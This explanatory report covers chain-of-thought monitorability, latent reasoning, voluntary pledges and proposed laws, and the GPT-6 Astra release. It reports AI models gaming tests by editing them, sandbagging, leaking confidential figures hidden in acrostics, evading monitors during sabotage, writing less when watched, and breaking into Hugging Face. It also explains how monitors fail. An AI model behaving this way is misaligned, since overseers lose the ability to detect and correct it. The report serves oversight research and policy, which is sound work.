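# Laws requiring AI developers to keep their models monitorable, and when to prefer them to voluntary pledges

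## How AI reasoning can be read, and how that can be lost

The most capable AI models work through a problem in ordinary text before they answer a hard question or take an action on a computer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought (CoT). Developers can read it, usually with the help of a second AI system, for signs that the model is about to cheat, deceive or do damage, which is called CoT monitoring. Monitorability is a broader term for how well an overseer can detect or predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning and actions.

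Newer designs can do more of the reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can read directly, and they may be cheaper to run. A monitorability law would require developers to preserve readable reasoning, or at least to measure how readable it is and disclose the results. Reasoning is readable today partly because of how models are built and partly because of how developers train them, so what such a law could protect depends on both.

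### Why models write their reasoning down

Nearly all leading models are transformers, a kind of neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text so far enters the bottom of a stack of layers as lists of numbers, one list per token. Each layer recomputes every list, using the output of the layer below for that token and the tokens before it. The top layer produces a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

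Results inside the stack can move upwards and forwards along the text, but never back down. The lower layers can use something the model works out near the top only if the model writes it out as a token, which enters at the bottom on the next pass. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long chain of steps, each building on the last, has to go through the written text at some point. In an invented example, a problem needs 500 such steps and one pass through the stack can manage 50, so the model has to write down intermediate results at least nine times.

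A transformer can do a vast amount of computation in parallel in a single pass, but only a limited amount in sequence. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) explains this limit and uses "opaque serial depth" to mean the longest run of computation a model can do without a readable intermediate step. Some problems cannot be solved in parallel. Under widely believed conjectures in complexity theory, these include certain kinds of planning, which helps overseers because planning is much of what they worry about.

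None of this guarantees that people can understand the text. A model could in principle use English words as a private code, but in practice it mostly writes as people do, because developers first train it on a huge amount of human text and the habit persists. Korbak and colleagues combine the two points in what they call the externalized reasoning property: on hard enough tasks a transformer must use the CoT as working memory, and by default humans can understand it. The architecture forces the model to use the CoT this way, but it does not guarantee readability, which comes from training.

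Training also explains why a model's written reasoning is worth reading. Developers teach models to reason by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to a correct final answer. In the simplest version, nobody grades the reasoning itself. There is therefore much less pressure on the chain of thought (CoT) than on the answers to look helpful and harmless, and it can contain things the answers would not, such as an intention to misbehave.

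### What a monitor does with the text

A chain-of-thought (CoT) monitor is an automated system that reads a model's reasoning, along with its actions and other relevant information, and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or send the case for closer review.

The best-known example comes from a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, which *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo) describes. A model was given a software task in which the code had to pass a test. The model wrote in its CoT that it intended to "fudge" the test, then changed the test so that the existing code would pass. A reviewer who saw only the edit would have had trouble telling whether it was legitimate, since programmers correct faulty tests all the time, but the CoT made the model's intention clear.

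OpenAI later built a large suite of evaluations and found the same thing more generally. Monitors that read the CoT did far better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor than shorter reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now monitors its frontier models this way in most settings, including every internal deployment in which the model can use tools. The CoT is also useful after an incident. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* points out that much of what is known about how they did it comes from the reasoning they left behind.

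### Necessity and habit

Korbak and about forty co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere published their paper in July 2025. Much of the later debate uses its terms. The paper gives two reasons why a chain of thought (CoT) may be monitorable.

Models write out their reasoning for two reasons. One is necessity. When a task is too hard to do without writing, the model has to write, even if it is trying to hide something. The other is propensity, meaning that a model tends to write out its reasoning even when it could manage without the text. Necessity is more reliable because it depends on a limit in the model's abilities, while propensity can change quickly. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported in March 2026 that models were bad at altering their reasoning on request. Six months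 later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 60.9% of cases on one set of tests, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

The necessity argument also has gaps, which Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. A model might write out harmless-looking reasoning and leave the incriminating part unwritten. Some dangerous actions may need little written reasoning, and the number of these will grow as models get better at thinking without text. A harmless-looking CoT on an easy task is therefore weak evidence of safety. Korbak and colleagues claim that sabotage, or a model copying itself out of its developer's control, probably does require long planning, but they call even this an open question.

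What they ask of developers is modest:

- develop standard evaluations of monitorability;
- publish the results in system cards, the safety and capability reports that developers release with their models;
- weigh the scores when deciding what to train and deploy.

A developer that went ahead with an unmonitorable architecture, for instance, would explain the decision in the system card. A developer whose model became harder to monitor during training might go back to an earlier version. They do not ask developers to preserve monitorability regardless of the tradeoffs. They think that some training on the reasoning itself could plausibly make models safer, and that a rigid commitment to leave the chain of thought alone would rule this out.

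### Three ways to lose it

**A change of architecture.** Latent reasoning is reasoning that a model carries in its internal numerical states and never writes as text. Journalists and researchers also call it "neuralese". In one design, called opaque recurrence, recurrent depth or a looped transformer, the internal states go through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes anything. According to Understanding AI, a 100-layer model looped twice might reason nearly as well as a 200-layer model while needing less memory. A more radical design skips the written token and feeds the model's final internal state back into its first layer as the next "thought". Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) adds another possibility, in which several AI agents pass internal states to one another instead of messages in words.

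All of these weaken necessity, since the written token is no longer the only way for information to get back to the lower layers. How much they weaken monitoring in practice is less clear. In the most direct test so far, *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) gave small looped models from ByteDance's Ouro family questions that included the correct answer as the user's guess. In the stress tests they also told the models to conceal what had driven their answer. A second model then checked whether the models acknowledged in their CoT that they had relied on the guess. Doubling the loops from the default four to eight cut the monitorability score of the 1.4-billion-parameter model from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering.

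The score barely moved on the other five kinds of task. Wang and colleagues also did not find looped models as a class to be less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth, though that comparison is noisy because the models also differed in their training data. The models are tiny by frontier standards, and only one family allowed the controlled comparison. The result tentatively suggests that the amount of looping matters more than whether a model loops at all.

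Latent states can also be read to some extent. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) surveys attempts to translate them back into text, some of which partly recover the intermediate steps in mathematical problems. These methods are still far from a monitor that could run on every action of a deployed agent.

**Training that rewards clean-looking reasoning.** If a developer penalises a model whenever its chain of thought (CoT) mentions cheating, the model may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating without mentioning it. Research at OpenAI, described in Korbak's talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025), suggests that the second outcome is a real danger, because using a CoT monitor as the source of reward during training compromises monitorability. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading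 developers' industry body, accordingly advises against training CoTs to "look nice", all else equal.

The pressure can also be indirect. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to please people may also tidy up the reasoning. Showing the CoT to users carries a similar risk, because a company whose customers read the raw reasoning has legal and reputational reasons to make it presentable. Korbak and colleagues declined to recommend public display for this reason, and legislators thinking of requiring it for transparency should consider the risk too.

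A model's reasoning can drift away from readable language if training rewards only the final answer, because nothing in that training keeps the reasoning legible. Earlier experiments found that language models trained this way can drift from proper English. Korbak observed in his talk that reasoning models already used some words in idiosyncratic ways, though he thought it unclear how much this hampered monitoring. Drift could happen without anyone intending it, just from training for longer with current methods.

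### What a rule on architecture would reach

A rule limiting opaque recurrence, or requiring a monitorable architecture (a design that can do long reasoning only by writing it out in readable text), addresses latent reasoning. It doesn't address drift or stop a developer from training an ordinary transformer to produce clean-looking CoTs. Those problems would need separate duties concerning training, or a test of the finished model that applies regardless of how the developer produced it.

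An architecture rule would still limit the damage from bad training, because on hard problems the information would have to pass through the text in some form, though it might be disguised. OpenAI says it has not seen evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text in Astra, which is reassuring for now.

Losses of monitorability that come from ordinary improvements in models are harder to legislate against. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two proxies for monitorability. One was what a model can do without a written chain of thought (its no-CoT capability), and the other was how well it can control what it writes in its chain of thought. Some architectural changes raised no-CoT capability, but so did better basic training in predicting text. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase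 control over the chain of thought. The researchers call both measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

Fortune (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth, or looping, and OpenAI replied that it had limited the extent. According to Gizmodo, Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed the model's fall in monitorability to its greater intelligence and not to its architecture. Understanding AI suspects that both contributed. If Korbak is right, a law banning looping would not have prevented that fall. It would only have closed off one way for later models to become much less monitorable.

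### Why developers might give it up anyway

Many people at the leading companies say they want to keep reasoning readable, and there is no reason to doubt them, but competition could push their companies to give it up. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that latent reasoning, which is not written out as text, could let a developer get more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. Suppose two competing companies would both prefer that neither adopted it. If one company expects its rival to switch, it will lose customers unless it switches too. If it expects its rival to hold back, it can gain by switching first. Switching looks better in both cases, so both companies may end up with models they cannot monitor, without either gaining on the other.

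Delaney and colleagues call this a coordination problem. Its severity depends on the "monitorability tax", the money or performance a developer gives up to keep a model monitorable. A small tax might cause no trouble, because developers themselves benefit from catching their models' mistakes. But much of the benefit of monitoring goes to people outside the company, who would bear the harm if an unmonitored system went wrong, and a competitor's prices do not reflect that.

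The temptation may also never become very strong. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) treats a complete shift to latent reasoning as an open question, because reasoning in natural language works well and training models to abandon it entirely would probably take a great deal of training. Partial shifts, such as looping, need much less.

Each remedy gives developers some assurance about what their rivals will do. A voluntary pledge is a public commitment that no statute requires, so the assurance depends on whether the developer keeps its word and whether others can check. A domestic law binds developers within one country's jurisdiction, whether or not they would have volunteered. An international agreement commits several governments to compatible rules, for use when a domestic law would only send the work abroad or give foreign competitors an advantage.

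## What voluntary pledges have achieved

Before writing a law, lawmakers should find out whether developers' voluntary pledges already keep models monitorable. These pledges are few and recent, and most concern how developers train the chain of thought (CoT) and what they report about it. The closest the industry has come to a pledge about architecture is a recommendation with a large exception.

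### What the companies have promised

OpenAI has made the most specific promises. On 23 April 2026 it released most of the tests it uses to measure monitorability, so that other developers could run them. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) announced the release and set out company policy. OpenAI would "aim to avoid applying strong optimization pressure directly to chains-of-thought", meaning it would try not to reward or punish a model for what it writes while reasoning. It would also report monitorability results in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models, and had already added them to the cards of four older ones.

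The wording gives OpenAI a lot of discretion. Weak or indirect pressure doesn't break the promise on training, even though indirect pressure can also tidy up a model's reasoning. The promise to report lasts only as long as CoT monitorability "remains an important layer" in the company's safety strategy, and OpenAI decides when it no longer is. Reporting could therefore stop just as the company gives up on readable reasoning, which is when outsiders would most want the numbers. Neither promise restricts architecture, so OpenAI could keep both and still build a model that did most of its thinking in latent states.

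The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's trade body, recommended in its *Issue Brief* (2026), published on 27 January, that developers, "all else equal", prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long serial reasoning. The preference would last until interpretability methods, which try to read a model's internal states directly, offer similar insight. The forum gave the example of a developer turning down a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read.

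The brief also says that other considerations might override its recommendations. A company that adopts looping because it makes a model far cheaper to run could fairly invoke this exception. The brief has no signatories and provides no way to complain that a member has ignored it.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said more about what they may show outsiders than about what they will build. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in October 2026 that it would "generally seek" to share architectural information with external evaluators when it was "highly relevant" to assessing risk, but warned that such information could easily leak. Google DeepMind said that it might let outsiders read raw chains of thought where a specific safety question justified it. An evaluator with such access might discover that a company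 had moved towards latent reasoning, but neither statement limits such a move.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's promises faced their first real test at the start of September 2026. *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, published by The Information, reported that a technique OpenAI had used to improve its forthcoming model would also make less of the model's thinking visible. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, described the technique as recurrent depth, or looping, in part of the model.

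Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X on 2 September that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). He also wrote that CoT monitoring might become more difficult for reasons that did not depend on changes of architecture. In 2025, he had co-written a paper with Korbak and colleagues that asked developers to weigh monitorability before deploying a model.

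Pachocki's worry about a race is reasonable, since even a mistaken belief that OpenAI had abandoned readable reasoning could push rivals to abandon it too. But a description of the architecture would have cleared up the confused reporting better than a post on X, and he put off giving one.

OpenAI released Astra the next day, along with its test results. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a "substantial decrease" in CoT monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary for general readers, included this finding among its seven main points.

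The tests compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some monitors received only the chain of thought, some received only actions and outputs, and some received everything. The monitors that received only the chain of thought and those that received everything did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning.

The main cause was that Astra's chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, so the monitor had little to read. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, most but not all of the gap closed. On one set of health questions, information that OpenAI had planted in the prompt shifted Astra's answers, while the chain of thought gave reasons that seemed unrelated to it.

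Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but in one test this was because Astra was worse at hiding what it did. Both models leaked the same confidential figures. Sol hid them in acrostics and image metadata, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous blocks of code. OpenAI did not credit Astra with better intentions.

Astra can also do much more without writing out its reasoning. Testing by the UK AI Security Institute suggested that the tasks it can manage without a chain of thought may have become about ten times longer. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research observed that it seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics this way, and called this extremely concerning.

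Astra also has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than GPT-5.5 Thinking, which followed instructions about its reasoning only 1.7% of the time. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about something else. Astra filled its chain of thought with descriptions of sunlight crossing a wooden desk and a ceramic mug by the window, then answered correctly.

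Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which OpenAI told it to. The company gave the model an ordinary coding job and a secret second one, such as disabling a monitoring system, then removed the secret instruction before showing the record to the monitor. Astra was much better than Sol at getting past monitors that read only the model's chain of thought. A sensitive monitor that was set up for the test and saw everything caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI's production system did less well, and Astra sometimes kept its sabotage below the alert level that pages the security team.

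In one evaluation, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its chain of thought could make it write much less, even without an instruction to evade the monitor.

### Why OpenAI released it anyway

OpenAI argued that a decline in monitoring matters less because Astra behaves better than Sol. It replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models and looked for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission or getting around security controls. Its monitor flagged 34 cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. OpenAI also argued that evasion may be confined to tasks that Astra can do without much written reasoning, because Astra did not seem able to disguise reasoning as ordinary text.

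This is a serious argument, but it relies on the tests reflecting how Astra behaves when nobody is testing it. Astra showed signs of knowing that it was in an evaluation in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded cases in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. But OpenAI found these signs by reading the models' chains of thought, and a model that writes less will give fewer signs that it has recognised a test. The case for releasing a less readable model therefore depended partly on being able to read its chain of thought.

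Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra for three days and was cautious for similar reasons. Astra falsified data far less often than Sol in these tests, but it expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

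OpenAI responded to the decline by promising "additional chain-of-thought monitoring" on the day of The Information's report, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. At launch, it extended monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools. It also promised not to accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations.

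This promise is about results, so in principle it could cover a harmful change of architecture, but OpenAI named no limit. OpenAI also said that it might maintain monitorability by other means, such as reading a model's internal activations, and acknowledged that these efforts might fail. It wrote that a few more declines like this one would probably leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour.

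### Whether OpenAI crossed a red line

Before Pachocki replied, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs a standards nonprofit, wrote that if the reports were true, OpenAI appeared to have crossed one of the industry's few "redlines". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that using recurrent depth was "potentially reckless".

The red line is hard to find in anything OpenAI had promised. In April, the company said that it would avoid strong direct pressure on the CoT and publish monitorability results. It reports being fairly confident that Astra's training involved no significant pressure of that kind, and it did publish the results. By its own account, OpenAI kept both promises, but monitorability still fell substantially. Better compliance would not have helped, because the promises did not cover what went wrong.

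The Frontier Model Forum's recommendation comes closest to Adler's red line, and outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI departed from it. OpenAI replied that it had limited its looping, which comes close to admitting that it used some. Davies and Bearman wrote in November that OpenAI still had not categorically confirmed the architecture.

OpenAI also has not ruled out that architecture contributed to the decline. It said in the system card that it was "quite confident" that architectural changes did not explain Astra's greater control over its CoT. That claim covers only control, and monitors did worse mainly because Astra wrote less. OpenAI also links the greater control to Astra's increased ability to work without a CoT, and in November its researchers found that some architectural changes increase that ability. Pachocki may still be right that architecture was not the main cause,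 but nobody outside the company has the information to check.

Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra itself than that other developers would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read the reasoning at all. A pledge is supposed to assure each company that its rivals are holding back. Here, rivals heard reports that a leading developer had adopted some looping, but not how much, and they may well have assumed it was extensive.

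A month later, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees who had been raising concerns about monitorability, Understanding AI reported. They were among the people best placed to say whether the company was keeping its word. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, were the 2025 paper's lead authors. Korbak said that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had invited to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

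The public record does not show who is right. Either way, a voluntary pledge depends heavily on employees who notice when their company is drifting away from it and are willing to say so. Employees who think they could lose their jobs for talking to an outside evaluator will probably say less.

### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's results

OpenAI's competitors have also reported problems, though milder ones. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, the Mythos class. It found that Claude Mythos 5.1, when given the most effective prompt, had slightly more control over its chain of thought than Mythos Preview. In its audits, Anthropic also keeps finding some reasoning that does not match what the model did, although its more powerful models do better.

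Google DeepMind described monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models". It still judged the model's chain of thought legible and informative, and found no spontaneous attempts to obscure it. After adjusting for reasoning length, Google DeepMind found that Argon had no more control over its chain of thought than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These results are a poor basis for ranking the companies, because the companies used different tests and mostly assessed themselves. The direction the results share is more informative. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) drew on the institute's own pre-release testing and found that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. This lends some support to Pachocki's view that the trend goes beyond looping. It also means that a pledge by one company, or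 about one technique, would leave much of the problem unaddressed.

### Pledges under pressure

Companies can also take back a promise when it becomes burdensome. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it intends to have as its models become more capable, and dropped a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Pausing would hurt Anthropic's competitive position most in that situation, but a promise to pause would also have done the most to slow a race. Anthropic made the change openly, and a company may have good reasons to abandon a promise that its rivals never matched. But a developer under the same pressure could drop a promise about monitorability just as easily.

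Newer pledges focus on giving outsiders access. In September Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company and examine its safety practices. Anthropic says these evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and will be able to watch training and talk to staff. This could be a real advance for monitorability, because an embedded evaluator could see an architectural change months before it appeared in a system card.

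The early evaluation arrangements are not fully independent. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first evaluator and will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for access, reporting and funding are not yet settled.

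On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other major developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits them to independent external auditors. No court can enforce it. As Tom's Guide points out, the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders may see, which risks they investigate and what the public learns. An auditor could choose to examine monitorability, but would need a standard to audit against, and the existing pledges don't provide one.

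### The case for pledges

Pledges still have advantages, the most obvious being speed. In July 2025 Korbak and his co-authors asked developers to create monitorability tests and publish the results. By the following April OpenAI had built a suite of tests, used it on several generations of models and released most of it for free. By September, sooner than most legislatures could have got a bill through committee, it was monitoring all use of Astra that involved tools, inside and outside the company.

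Pledges are also easier to correct than laws. In one of OpenAI's tests for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly, monitorability appeared to drop late in a training run. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging by then, so the monitor had almost nothing to detect and the score largely reflected chance. Guan and colleagues changed the method to use one batch of samples to establish whether there is a real effect to detect and a separate batch to measure how well the monitor detects it. The misleading late results no longer qualify for reporting. A statute that required the old formula would have produced a false decline, and amending the statute might have taken years.

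The correction also depended on knowledge that developers have and governments mostly lack. OpenAI's researchers could read the raw samples and compare them with what was happening in training. An agency would have needed the same access and staff who could use it.

The best evidence for pledges is OpenAI's disclosure about Astra, its flagship model. OpenAI told the public that the model had become harder to monitor, and published unflattering examples, at a time when it especially wanted good publicity. Not all of this was strictly voluntary. TNW notes that OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires a report on a model's evaluations to the EU's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. But OpenAI chose to make the results public. A law that punished low scores could make companies less willing to look for problems in their models, and lawmakers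 should take that risk seriously.

Pledges have not given outsiders the power to act on what developers disclose. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, treats voluntary commitments as the mechanism that governs the most capable AI systems in practice today. He borrows a test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens: people must be able to see what an organisation does, a competent body must be able to demand an explanation, and that body must be able to impose consequences. Astra's system card disclosed a good deal, and researchers, journalists and at least one US senator, Chris Van Hollen, pressed OpenAI for an explanation, but none of them could impose consequences. Davies and Bearman conclude from the release that reputational pressure alone may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

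## Choosing what the law should measure

A law on monitorability would need a test that two competent inspectors could run on the same model with roughly the same result. The voluntary pledges lack such a test. Researchers have proposed measuring how much hidden computation a design allows, what a model can do without writing anything down, how often a monitor detects what it is meant to detect, and how accurately the written reasoning describes what the model did. A model could do well on any one of these measures and still be hard to monitor.

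### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, took their definition of depth from the theory of computation. In that theory, a circuit breaks a calculation into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Its depth is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output. Operations that can happen at the same time don't add depth. For example, adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions but has a depth of only ten, because a circuit can add the numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on.

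Many circuits can compute the same function f, and the definition uses the shallowest:

depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of length(P))

The circuits can't be vastly larger than the model (formally, their size must be at most polynomial in its number of parameters). Without that limit, a lookup table of every possible input and answer could make a deep model look shallow. Someone then marks the points in the computation that people can read, which in an ordinary transformer are the written tokens. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one readable point and the next.

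Nobody can realistically find the shallowest circuit for a large model, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on its depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of Google models whose designs are public. They released a free program that calculates a bound from a model's code in a few seconds. Its bounds are about 28% higher than the hand-derived ones because it misses some shortcuts.

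| Model | Depth worked out by hand | Depth calculated by program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 14,856 |

Within this family depth rises with size, but a bigger model need not be deeper. The program gave a depth of only 4,096 for a design with 91 billion parameters that uses about 11 billion of them for each token. (It assumed much shorter texts, which lowers the figure slightly.)

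Layers are easier to picture than circuits, so this example uses a hypothetical model with 60 layers. Each layer that the computation passes through between one written token and the next counts as one step.

| Illustrative design | Layer-steps between written tokens | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 60-layer transformer | 60 | 5,160 |
| Same model, with a 20-layer block looped 8 times | 40 + 160 = 200 | 17,200 |
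| Same model, feeding an internal state back for 1,000 steps | 60 × 1,000 = 60,000 | 5,160,000 |

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026, written for Redwood Research) gives a formula for depth, which the last column uses to check the layer count. For a standard transformer with L layers, internal width d and a text of S tokens, depth is roughly L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17), with the logarithms rounded up. If the invented model has a width of 8,192 and reads up to 131,072 tokens, each layer adds 86 steps whatever the design. The layer count is therefore proportional to depth for ordinary transformers, simple loops and latent reasoning.

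The measure can be misleading for some newer designs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, runs a long chain of tiny calculations in each of its 61 layers. These chains add 12,200 steps to one path through the model, although each handles only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned. Sheffield and colleagues consider the resulting high score a flaw in their definition, since calculations that small couldn't carry dangerous reasoning. Layer count can also understate depth. In one variant of looping, each pass can use results that later passes stored for earlier tokens, so the true depth grows with every token while the layer count stays at 200.

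The two teams also get different depths for the same model, Gemma 3 1B. Sheffield and colleagues put it at 1,954, less than half of Google DeepMind's 4,490, mainly because their definition allows more computation in each operation. If a statute set a maximum depth without fixing the method, developers could choose whichever method gave the lowest figure. For models with secret designs, Sheffield and colleagues suggest reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculated in the same way, which removes most of this problem.

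The measurement also depends on what counts as readable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues left largely to judgement. Sheffield and colleagues propose that a model's text counts if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, and if the developer has neither added new kinds of output, such as invented symbols or lists of numbers, nor retrained the model to treat the text as a code for some other kind of data. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't disqualify the text, even if the text ends up garbled. They chose this rule so that a developer could work out the depth of a design before training it, which none of the other measures allows.

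The disadvantage of measuring depth is that a developer could truthfully report a low depth for a model whose chain of thought nobody could follow. The developer could also pass internal states through blocks of text that only another model could decode. The rule excludes this, but an inspector would have to recognise it. If a company's AI agents already loop deeply, their depth may not show whether they send one another words or internal states.

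Depth is most useful for detecting a wholesale move to latent reasoning. Among open models that reason in text, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000, and they estimate that ordinary scaling would make models only about 22% deeper each year. The latent design in the table is roughly 300 times deeper than the deepest of those open models.

Smaller changes are harder to interpret. Pachocki has said that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Sheffield and colleagues point out that open models have barely become deeper since then. The same may be true of OpenAI's earlier models, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. If Pachocki is right, a law that capped depth at twice GPT-4's would have allowed Astra, which OpenAI found substantially harder to monitor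 in its own tests.

### What a model can do without writing

Unlike depth, which describes what a design permits, no-CoT capability describes what a finished model can do without a written chain of thought. To measure it, a tester gives the model problems, forbids it to write out any reasoning and counts how many it solves. The result means little on its own, because a more capable model will usually solve more problems whether or not it can write out its reasoning.

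Redwood Research proposes comparing a model's score without a chain of thought with its overall score, and suggests using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Suppose, for illustration, that past models gained one point without a chain of thought for every two points they gained overall. If a new architecture adds four points without a chain of thought and two points overall, it has probably moved some of the model's reasoning to where monitors can't read it.

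The main difficulty is getting the model to perform as well as it can. Sheffield and colleagues note that a model told to answer immediately may not use its full ability, and might even underperform on purpose. Testers can train it on similar problems first, but heavy training may teach it new skills. Nobody has settled how much preparation is right, and for an unfamiliar architecture the fair kind may also be unclear. A developer that wanted a low score could keep the preparation light or pick problems that need a lot of writing.

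Comparing the two scores can also be falsely reassuring, because if they rise together, the ratio stays normal even as the model becomes able to do more without anyone reading its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate of a tenfold increase for Astra is worrying whatever happened to the model's overall score. A regulator would need both numbers, and would also want results on the abilities that matter most, such as sabotage, which a general index may not reflect.

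A high no-CoT score doesn't show that a model hides anything, but it warns overseers how much they could miss.

### Whether a monitor catches it

The most direct approach is to show a monitor some reasoning and see what it detects. OpenAI published its "Monitoring Monitorability" suite in December 2025. The suite has 13 evaluations, covering 24 test environments, and they come in three types:

- Intervention tests change the model's prompt or surroundings, for instance by adding a hint, and ask whether a monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer.
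- Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematical problem that only certain theorems can solve. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to say which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests use a fact about the result that testers can check independently, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task, and ask whether the monitor can predict it.

Intervention tests are hard to score because the model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose a model picks a certain answer 20% of the time without a hint and 80% of the time with a hint toward it. The hint must account for at least 60 of every 80 hinted answers, or three quarters. The monitor gets full marks if it reports the hint's influence in at least three quarters of those answers. If it reports it in only 30%, it scores 0.30 ÷ 0.75, or 0.4. The monitor doesn't have to identify which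 answers the hint caused, because the experiment can't show that.

That score covers only the cases a monitor should catch. OpenAI's charts use g-mean², whose standard definition is the share of real cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the innocent ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the innocent cases.

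OpenAI found most frontier reasoning models fairly monitorable. The results varied by subject, and monitorability was very low on a test of whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is telling users what they want to hear. In two large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose early on and then changed little. OpenAI warned that larger runs might turn out differently, and nine months later it reported a sharp decline for Astra, which shows how quickly such findings can become outdated. In preliminary experiments, asking the model follow-up questions helped monitors, mostly through the reasoning it wrote before replying. The replies alone helped less.

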